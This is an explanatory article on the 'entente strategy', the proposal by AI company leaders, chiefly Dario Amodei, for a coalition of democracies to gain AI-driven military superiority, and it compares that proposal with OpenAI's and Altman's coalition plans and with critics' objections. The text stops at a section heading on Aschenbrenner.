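# The entente strategy: AI lab leaders' case for democratic military superiority through AI

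## Who proposed it, when, and the terms needed to follow it

The entente strategy is a proposal for democratic countries to form a coalition, gain a clear lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and use that lead to achieve military superiority. It assumes that AI is becoming strong enough to shift the balance of power between states. The coalition would also share AI's benefits with the countries that support it, until even its adversaries preferred joining to competing. The best-known statement of the idea is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. Amodei hoped that adversaries would eventually "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

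Amodei started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic. Most of his essay concerns medicine, poverty and the future of work. The strategy takes up a few paragraphs in a section on peace and governance, where he offers it as his "current guess" at the best approach. In a footnote, he credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, that he says sets out roughly the same strategy. "Entente" is French for an understanding, and English speakers mostly know the word from the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

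Three months before Amodei, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" on AI in a newspaper article that Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes at length. His terms were milder than Amodei's.

### The basic terms

Amodei writes of "powerful AI" because he finds the commoner term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, imprecise. He has in mind a model, probably similar in form to the language models behind today's chatbots, with six properties:

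- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do through text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It takes on tasks of hours, days or weeks and completes them by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
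- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as human colleagues would.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Their number matters as much as their intelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million such geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone production and weapons research. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Anthropic (2025) told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or 2027, and in June 2026 Amodei still thought it was a year or two away if progress continued as it had.

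A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models of its day. The "frontier" is the best that any model can do at a given moment. People in this debate usually measure a lead in time. If one side is eight months ahead, the other side's best model today is about as good as the leader's was eight months ago.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. It matters because of scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better across a wide range of tasks as developers train them with more compute. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this, while they were still at OpenAI. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates it with invented figures: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks,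 a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that this cost was falling by about three quarters a year. Companies have spent the savings on training even better models instead of buying fewer chips. Compute also limits how many copies of a trained model can run at once, so a country short of chips is likely to have weaker models and run fewer copies of them.

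Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell abroad. Here the term mostly refers to American limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The first chip controls date from 2022, and in October 2023 Washington extended them to the H800, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the original rules had allowed into China. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), American export law as of May 2026 covered the sale of a chip but not the remote use of one in another country's data centre.

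Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than reaching the same level unaided, and labs routinely do it with their own models. American companies object to distillation without permission. Anthropic accuses labs in China of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and calls these campaigns "distillation attacks".

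Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI still. In 2024 Amodei thought it would probably happen but would matter less than many people imagined, because experiments, hardware and other limits would slow progress however capable AI became. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reported that AI wrote much of the code at Anthropic and that a generation of AI able to build the next one by itself might be only one or two years off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave this feedback as the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. His hope that the entente strategy could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one rests on recursive self-improvement, because the side with the best AI would also have the best help in building its successor.

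### Why chips are the easiest input to restrict

To build a frontier model, a company needs skilled researchers, data, electricity and chips. A foreign government can do little to restrict the first three, and Anthropic acknowledges that China has world-class researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy. Chips are the easiest of these to restrict because they are physical goods that very few companies can make, most of them in the United States or countries friendly to it. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design AI chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs, and Samsung in South Korea competes with it. Samsung and the American company Micron also make the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The chip factories' hardest tools to replace come from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells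 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits onto silicon. A coalition that includes these countries can therefore withhold the finished chips, the memory or the tools. Large purchases are also hard to hide. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and he argued that a buyer might conceal $1 billion of trade but would struggle to conceal $10 billion. Restrictions do not cut China off completely. It has its own chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, which Amodei rated in early 2025 as substantially less capable than Nvidia's best, and Anthropic says smugglers still get banned American chips to Chinese labs.

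### The texts in order

The argument developed over about two and a half years, mostly in essays that the company leaders published themselves.

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on the race to superintelligence by a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm.
- 25 July 2024: Altman's op-ed "Who will control the future of AI?", in *The Washington Post*.
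- October 2024: Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which contains the entente strategy.
- 6 January 2025: Amodei and Pottinger's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed written with a former US deputy national security adviser.
- January 2025: Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a response to the Chinese company whose cheap, capable models had just startled investors.
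- 26 January 2026: Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks of powerful AI.
- 14 May 2026: Anthropic's *2028*, which contrasts a large American lead with a neck-and-neck race.
- June 2026: Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which returns to the coalition and says more about its rules.
- September 2026: Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks the industry to slow down.

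The September essay introduced the term "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, alone or by agreement, so that work on safety can keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favourably, but he was somewhat suspicious of letting the industry police itself. Amodei still supported competing with China. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he kept export controls in the plan and rejected a halt to AI development, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

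### Where things stood in late 2026

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has no single equivalent, but it has many more capable developers, which Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes as a rotating cast of dozens. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Anthropic estimated in May that the gap was "at least several months", and in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that it could reach nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the smallest on record, but that figure measures performance and does not convert neatly into months.

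### The positions, and what divides them

Amodei and Anthropic want democracies to lead in AI so they can set the terms on which it enters the world. Altman also wants an American-led coalition, and he emphasizes security, infrastructure, trade rules and global norms. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to bring a decisive military advantage, and he expects the US government to take a direct part in building it.

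Some critics fear that a race makes loss of control more likely, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. Others warn that a state which sees a rival nearing superiority may sabotage or attack it first. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a related criticism, that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like threats to another. Chinese officials and scholars also object to a plan that treats their country as the adversary. Other writers doubt that AI development is a race anyone can win.

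Much of the disagreement concerns four questions. Can chip controls preserve a lead long enough to matter? Would such a lead let the coalition extract concessions from a nuclear-armed state? Would countries outside the coalition accept its terms in return for access to AI? If the democracies did gain superiority, would it last, and would they remain democracies while they held it?

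## Amodei's argument for a coalition of democracies

The entente strategy comes late in *Machines of Loving Grace*, after three sections on how AI could cure diseases, improve mental health and lift countries out of poverty. Even if all of this goes well, Amodei argues, people would still be a threat to one another. He thinks prosperity only loosely promotes democracy and peace, and he recalls how often people have overestimated its effect. At the start of the twentieth century, many believed they had put war behind them. In the early 1990s, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy, and a decade later American policymakers expected free trade to liberalise China. None of these hopes came true, and by 2024 Amodei saw the world heading into "a second Cold War".

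### The argument in seven steps

Amodei writes continuous prose, but his reasoning breaks down into seven steps. He argues for some of them and takes others for granted.

1. AI does not favour democracy by nature. Amodei argues this. More intelligence tends to reduce disease and poverty, but a conflict has people on both sides and AI can help either. It may even help autocrats more, because propaganda and surveillance are two of their main tools and AI improves both.
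2. AI-run autocracy could be permanent. The 2024 passage offers little support for this beyond calling AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". He gave his reasons in January 2026: dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas machines would not.
3. Democracies must therefore set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He wants this both to keep autocracies from overpowering democracies and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies. The conclusion follows only if no agreement between the two sides could do the same job, which he assumes in 2024 and defends later.
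4. A coalition of democracies can gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". It would secure its own supply chain, scale up its models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. In 2024 he lists these methods without showing that they would work.
5. The coalition can turn that advantage into "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. This is an assumption. He does not say which weapons would provide the superiority, how long armies would need to field them, or how large a lead the coalition would need. Elsewhere in the essay he stresses that the physical world slows down even very intelligent systems, and that would presumably apply to arms factories too.
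6. The coalition can win supporters by offering the benefits of AI, the carrot, to "a wider and wider group of countries". He supports this with an analogy to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.
7. As support grows, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off if they "give up competing with democracies". Amodei assumes this as well.

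If every step works, autocracies could no longer conquer or sabotage the democracies, and the democracies "may be able to" turn their superiority into a durable advantage. Amodei calls the most hopeful outcome an "eternal 1991". He warns that this will be very difficult, requiring close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance the carrot and the stick.

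Amodei devotes most of his reasoning to the danger, and his remedy rests largely on assumption. He calls it "very important" that democracies have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, but describes the coalition as only his "current guess" at how to get there. Several of his critics accept his account of the danger but want a different remedy.

The case is strongest for someone who already believes that powerful AI is coming soon whatever any one country does. Amodei defended that belief in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democratic world stopped, and he saw no way to enforce a promise from them to stop. If those premises hold, the only open question is who builds powerful AI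 first, and a coalition that shares its gains looks better than a dictatorship that keeps them.

### What supporters and rivals would each get

Amodei makes different demands of supporters and rivals, although he describes the rivals' deal as "the same bargain as the rest of the world".

A country that backs the coalition's strategy to promote democracy receives a share of what powerful AI produces in return. The preceding section of the essay gives an idea of how large that share could be. Amodei thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's present income per head in five to ten years. In the 2024 version, a country that declines to support the coalition misses its share, but Amodei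 threatens no other penalty.

Under Amodei's proposal, a rival that stops competing receives "all the benefits" and avoids a fight with a stronger enemy. If it refuses, it gets no share, faces a growing bloc of the coalition's supporters, and remains militarily inferior. Amodei does not define competing. He could mean that the rival must stop training frontier models, limit its armed forces, or merely not challenge the coalition abroad, which are very different concessions. Nothing in the passage requires the rival to hold elections, so in principle an autocracy could accept the deal and remain one.

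Amodei hopes that democracies with superior AI could "win the information war" by offering people everywhere information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He does not think democracies would need to spread propaganda, because he expects free information to weaken dictators on its own. A ruler who read the whole section would have good reason to doubt that he could stop competing and stay in power, so the bargain is least attractive to the governments that Amodei most needs to accept it.

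Offering AI's benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's view of who should receive them. In a footnote to his January 2025 post on DeepSeek, he wrote that the goal was not to deny China or any other authoritarian country AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life, only to keep them from military dominance. "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI," he added. But a government gains little by supporting the coalition if its country gets those benefits regardless. Withholding them as leverage would make people in uncooperative countries wait longer for treatments that already exist. The coalition could perhaps share finished products such as medicines with everyone and reserve chips and the most capable models for its supporters, but Amodei does not make that distinction.

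### The RAND paper behind the name

The RAND paper that Amodei credited with the name might have settled some of these points, but as of December 2026 RAND does not appear to have published it, at least not under the title he gave, "entente strategy". His one-sentence footnote is the only public account of its contents. Tegmark wrote in his critique, *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, that both Amodei and RAND used the name, but he did not cite a RAND document either.

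The closest published match came out two months after Amodei's essay. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to start working hard with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, and to adopt an intelligence and defence agenda that went far beyond checking the safety of companies' products. Their co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND. Amodei knew at least some of this group, since he thanked Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for comments on his June 2026 essay. However, the paper has a different title and came from a different publisher, the Hoover Institution, and nothing public shows that it was the text Amodei had in mind.

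RAND's later publications do not promote a single strategy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, described six archetypal strategies that the United States could draw on. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed a plan for avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI and specified that it was not a plan for winning the race. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on a policy exercise, uses the word "entente" in nearly the opposite sense to Amodei's. The participants most worried about safety were willing to sacrifice absolute advantage over China to reach an entente. Amodei's footnote is therefore weak evidence that RAND as an institution supports his plan.

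### One powerful bloc or two: the texts of January 2025

In January 2025, Amodei addressed how a coalition could gain a lead in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, which called for stronger American controls on chip exports. They argued that Huawei's chips were weak and that China might not be able to make enough of them. They noted that there was "not a single noteworthy cluster" of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China, and took this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home.

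A few weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's achievement was real but roughly what one should expect. He judged that DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older.

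He also thought the low cost of training V3 was in line with the normal trend. With costs falling about fourfold a year, a model as good as the American ones should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. V3 was weaker, by a factor of about two on his generous estimate, so a cost about eight times lower would have been "totally normal". DeepSeek was not short of hardware either. According to press reports, it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many. He thought the export controls had always been meant to keep millions of chips from reaching China, not tens of thousands.

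Whether China could get those millions of chips would decide which of two worlds emerged in 2026 or 2027. In one, a bipolar world, both the United States and China would have powerful AI. Amodei did not expect a stable balance. Even if their AI systems were equally good, he thought China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Together with its industrial base, that could help it take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything".

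In a unipolar world, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. Amodei wrote that the world would be unipolar "at least temporarily" and that it was unclear whether this would last. He saw "at least the possibility" that the countries in the lead could make their advantage durable through recursive self-improvement, so the democracies "might" take a commanding and long-lasting lead. He was much firmer about how to achieve this, and called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

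Amodei's argument depends heavily on his pessimism about the bipolar world. If two equally capable sides could deter each other, a democracy would have much less reason to seek superiority rather than parity. Amodei rejects that outcome because he thinks China would turn equal AI into greater military power, but he spends only two sentences of the post on this claim and offers no evidence on military spending or procurement. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* guesses that an American AI dystopia would be preferable to a Chinese one, but objects that "those aren't really the only choices available to us".

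Amodei addressed one alternative, an agreement with China, in a talk that spring, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He supported dialogue with Beijing but was "not especially optimistic" about it. He could imagine laws restraining companies within the democratic world, but he found it hard to imagine two rival states slowing down significantly when the technology might be worth more, economically and militarily, than everything else put together. He thought a limited agreement might be possible on the danger that AI systems could act on their own against human interests, especially if strong evidence showed that the danger was close. He also said that whoever came to dominate AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere".

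The same talk gives an early picture of how a coalition might treat countries in the middle. Amodei supported the diffusion rule, a Biden administration regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for buying American AI chips. Most developed countries could buy freely, while China and Russia faced restrictions. Countries in between could have very large numbers of chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed that they were not working for China. He worried that if datacentres were built in countries with "divided loyalties", the governments there could one day keep them.

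### Whom to fear: the essay of January 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a much darker essay than *Machines of Loving Grace*, explains what Amodei wants the coalition to prevent. He describes four uses of powerful AI that could help a government seize or keep power. Swarms of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all of a country's electronic communications and pick out the disloyal. AI companions that had known people for years could reshape their opinions. An AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could advise a ruler on how to combine all three. Amodei compares a country facing such an opponent without AI of its own to mice at war with humans.

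He then ranks the actors he worries about, in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. It is also an autocracy that already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. Amodei adds that the Chinese people themselves are the likeliest victims.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They need some of these tools for defence, but the tools take so few people to operate that a government could use them to get around its own constitutional safeguards.
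3. Other non-democratic countries with large datacentres. They do not build frontier models, but they could seize the datacentres on their soil and run such models there.
4. AI companies. They control the models, the datacentres and the expertise, and some of them reach tens or hundreds of millions of users. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

The order of Amodei's list reflects capability at least as much as repression. He places the democracies above every autocracy except China, and he briefly dismisses North Korea because it has no significant AI industry. In 2024 he had presented authoritarians as the threat and democracies as the answer. By 2026 he ranked the coalition's own members second on his list and compared them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects.

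His aims towards autocracies also became more confrontational. He writes that the only way to respond to autocratic threats is at some level "to match and outclass them militarily". In his view, a coalition that achieved predominance in powerful AI could defend itself, "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he favours treating some uses of AI, such as large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda, as crimes against humanity. He also raises the possibility, though only as a stronger version of his position, that autocracy will become as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. If the coalition adopted that version, a rival could no longer accept the 2024 bargain and remain an autocracy.

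Amodei also argues that a balance of power would not be enough. A country needs comparably powerful AI to defend itself against powerful AI, but keeping up may become impossible because recursive self-improvement could give the leader a "runaway advantage". AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even if several powers stayed level, each could oppress its own people indefinitely, as the three superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Amodei is also not confident that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker with powerful AI.

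This is a better argument against parity than the one in the DeepSeek post, because it does not depend on China being unusually good at military spending. If a runaway advantage is possible, the coalition of democracies could also gain one, and China would have the same reason to fear it.

Amodei also sees the lead as a way to slow AI development slightly, though he considers stopping it impossible. If democracies denied autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, they would gain a "buffer" of a few years that they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. In a footnote he rules out a longer buffer, because China will eventually make its own chips. But every month that the democracies use for caution reduces their military lead by a month. Amodei wants them to use part of the buffer and still "comfortably beat the autocracies", which requires a large lead to begin with.

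### Six goals and a promise of sovereignty: the essay of June 2026

By June 2026 Amodei had stopped using the word "entente", but *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains his most detailed plan for the coalition. In it, he objects to treating AI as just another American export to spread around the world. He expects AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. If a country with powerful AI faced one without it, or even one three years behind, he writes that the conflict "could be the equivalent" of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

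Amodei does not explain the basis for the comparison, and it fits poorly with his other estimates. The Marines of the 1940s were more than four centuries ahead of the last medieval armies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he expected powerful AI to compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, and at that rate a three-year lead would equal about thirty years of ordinary progress. An army with weapons thirty years ahead of its enemy's would have a great advantage, but a much smaller one than the Marines would have had over a medieval army. The comparison makes more sense for a country that has no powerful AI at all. A three-year lead is also far larger than the gap of several months between the best American and Chinese models in 2026, so the coalition would first have to widen its lead.

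He proposes six goals for the coalition:

- Manage the AI supply chain. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. He calls two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step.
- Coordinate on AI's risks. Members would adopt compatible safety rules for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons.
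- Share AI's benefits. Members could, for instance, harmonise their approval of medicines so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner.
- Defend one another. Members would ensure that together they produce enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and classified computing capacity, and they would share intelligence.
- Reject AI-powered repression. Every member would need safeguards against the use of AI to oppress its own people.
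- Cooperate on the economy. Job losses caused by AI could spread across borders, so members would coordinate their efforts to support employment and incomes.

Amodei promises that members would stay sovereign and keep full control of their own affairs, but the goal on repression qualifies that promise by setting conditions on domestic matters. He wants members to have safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States. These include bans on using fully autonomous weapons at home and on bulk government purchases of citizens' data. Courts and legislatures would oversee military AI, and people facing government action would have AI as capable as the government's own. The promise still makes sense if countries accept the conditions voluntarily and can leave when they like. However, a country that left would lose chips, intelligence and protection, so leaving would become less practical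 as its economy and defence grew more dependent on them. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a member met the standards, or how the coalition would make decisions.

Membership would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and expand to less naturally aligned countries willing to meet the standards, and ideally to the whole world. Amodei wants the coalition to make membership as attractive as possible and the consequences of staying outside clear. He is inconsistent about those consequences, proposing at one point to deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition and shortly afterwards only to "adversaries". A country that wants neither to join nor to side with China could buy advanced chips only under the second proposal. In his 2024 version, such a country would only have missed out on benefits.

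| | October 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Robust military superiority" and the spread of democracy | Joint defence of members; containing and outcompeting repressive regimes |
| Threat | Authoritarian states | The Chinese Communist Party first, then AI-capable democracies, other non-democracies with large datacentres, and AI companies |
| Offer | A share of AI's benefits for supporters; the benefits and no war for rivals that stop competing | Chips, benefits, mutual defence, shared safety rules and economic cooperation for members that meet the standards |
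| Who may join | "A wider and wider group of countries", eventually including rivals | Aligned democracies first, then any country that meets the standards |

The most important change is to the condition for joining, which in 2024 was to help promote democracy abroad and in 2026 is to limit what a member's own government does with AI. Some countries may find the newer condition easier to accept, because a state that is not fully democratic could conceivably meet it without holding freer elections. It is harder for China to accept, because the 2024 offer called for China to stop competing and did not mention how it governed itself. Under the 2026 version, the Communist Party would have to give up AI-powered repression before it could share in the benefits, and if it refused, the coalition would try to contain it.

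## OpenAI's version and Aschenbrenner's

Altman called for a coalition in *The Washington Post* three months before Amodei's essay, but he asked much less of it than Amodei did. He described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to them. In the other, authoritarian states and movements use AI to keep and expand their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He expected an authoritarian state that led in AI to keep the scientific and medical benefits to itself, force companies to hand over user data, and develop new tools for spying and cyberattack. America was ahead in mid-2024, but he thought it could easily lose its lead, and he told Axios (2024) that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington.

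### What the op-ed asks for, and what it leaves out

Altman wants the American government and the AI industry to get four things right:

- Security. Companies should defend their data centres against hackers who might steal training data or model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model.
- Infrastructure. Government and industry should jointly build far more data centres and power plants, and train more researchers and engineers.
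- Commercial diplomacy. Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code may sit in data centres abroad. Developers in partner countries should have ready access to open-source models.
- Global norms. Countries need new ways to agree on safe development, with a role for poorer nations. Altman suggests three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the network of national AI safety institutes, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's addresses.

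Altman never asks for military superiority. The only weapons he mentions are the cyberweapons he expects authoritarian states to build. He does not threaten China or Russia or ask them to give anything up. He wants clarity on export controls rather than tighter limits. He says setting global norms will require the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue".

Altman's plan has limited leverage, and it applies to countries in the middle. Many governments want better access to AI, and Altman expects America's lead to make it easier to bring them into the coalition. He suggests an investment fund that would help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". This is close to the incentive Amodei proposes, but Altman doesn't back it with a threat.

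Altman does not say how large a lead the coalition needs, what it would mean for democratic AI to "prevail", or what the coalition should do if China catches up anyway. He also does not propose binding rules for American AI companies. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found a "general undertone" in the op-ed that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Most of his requests would also help OpenAI, which needs electricity, data centres and foreign customers.

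### A harder line in 2025

OpenAI's language about China became harsher the following year. In March 2025 the company sent the Trump administration its proposals for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote in them that American AI had to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI", and warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He did not repeat Altman's call for a dialogue with Beijing.

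Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers of the Biden administration's diffusion rule but let many more countries into the top tier. A country could qualify by committing to use AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom, provided there was little risk that it would pass American chips on to others. The middle tier would contain only countries that had failed to stop American chips from reaching China or its partners, and they could move up by earning it. China and a few countries aligned with it would have no access to "democratic AI systems". Lehane also proposed coordinated bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips, and a "Compact for AI" that would ease allies' access to capital and supply chains and set common standards for protecting data centres.

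One of his principles conflicts with the entente strategy. Lehane wrote that under democratic AI, governments must not use AI to control their citizens "or to threaten or coerce other states". A democracy that followed this rule could not use AI as the stick in Amodei's strategy. Read literally, the rule would even forbid deterrence, which also relies on threats. Lehane probably did not intend this, because he also urged the government to fund custom models, trained on classified data, for tasks such as geospatial intelligence and secret nuclear work. He does not explain how to distinguish defence from coercion. When OpenAI (2025) described democratic AI again two months later, its examples covered users' freedom, free markets and governments that amass control, but not the treatment of other states.

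Lehane used the competition with China to argue for domestic policies that OpenAI wanted. He asked Washington to override state AI laws. He also argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost access to copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". This lobbying is a reason for caution about how close he says the race is.

By then DeepSeek had also undercut Altman's prediction that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on the benefits of AI. Lehane complained partly that DeepSeek's models were "freely available". He argued that users gave up their privacy and security in exchange.

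OpenAI began building its own coalition in May 2025 with a programme called OpenAI for Countries, part of Stargate, its project with Oracle and SoftBank to build AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI offered partner countries help building domestic data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a start-up fund financed jointly with local investors. In return, the countries would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI planned a first phase of ten projects, in coordination with the American government.

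This is a commercial bargain between unequal partners. In a companion document on security, OpenAI listed three principles for the programme: maintain its technological lead, build a broad coalition for American-made AI, and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Nobody would have access to the inner workings of OpenAI's models without the company's direct approval. A partner could therefore gain jobs, services and more control over its own data while still depending on an American company for the models themselves. The programme also limits what a partner government can demand, because OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* applies the company's "red-line principles" on safety and human rights to these deployments too.

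OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) also gives Stargate a security purpose, describing it as a "strategic capability" that would protect the United States and its allies. This protection is supposed to come from ensuring that democratic principles shape AI, and the document does not call for superior armed forces.

### Altman's return to diplomacy in 2026

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both assume that a lead in AI could bring a decisive advantage. *AI and International Security*, a February 2026 paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, treats this as an open question. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and found nobody who was confident of predicting the outcome. They argue that much depends on whether AI improves smoothly as developers add resources or makes sudden jumps. If progress is smooth, a country that is behind loses little by waiting,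 but sudden jumps might make a small lead decisive and give that country a stronger motive to attack before it was too late. They also say the leading country could seek an international agreement to preserve "rough parity", an option that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both reject.

By September, OpenAI was promoting cooperation with China again. On 21 September it published proposals for international safety standards, which Curi (2026) describes in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. Countries would classify, track and report AI incidents in the same way, whether they happened in tests or in the real world, and national AI safety institutes would help set the standards. The next day, Capelouto (2026) reported the view of Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*.

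On 23 September, Altman warned the United Nations Security Council that people could lose control of AI and that a few could use it to concentrate power. According to a Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he said that no person, company or country should use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He considered even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe unacceptable, and said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Pearl's *Altman and Amodei Performed Their Stop-Us-From-Murdering-the-World Routine* (2026) quotes his request for "accurate and speedy incident reporting".

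The speech is hard to reconcile with the op-ed, where Altman had written that leadership in AI was about "exporting the values that the technology upholds". He could answer that customers are free to choose American AI, so nobody imposes anything on them. That answer is weaker if the United States also organises bans on the Chinese alternatives, as OpenAI proposed in 2025.

Altman appears to have played only a small part in that week's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders* (Wang, 2026) listed him among the executives due to attend the dinner. The two presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026), which fits well with OpenAI's proposals. But American and Chinese officials had already discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents on the weekend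 before OpenAI published its proposals, so the company probably did not originate the idea. Trump was also much less interested than Altman in global institutions. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported his remark as Altman and Amodei were on their way to the United Nations to ask for such oversight.

### Aschenbrenner on why months could matter

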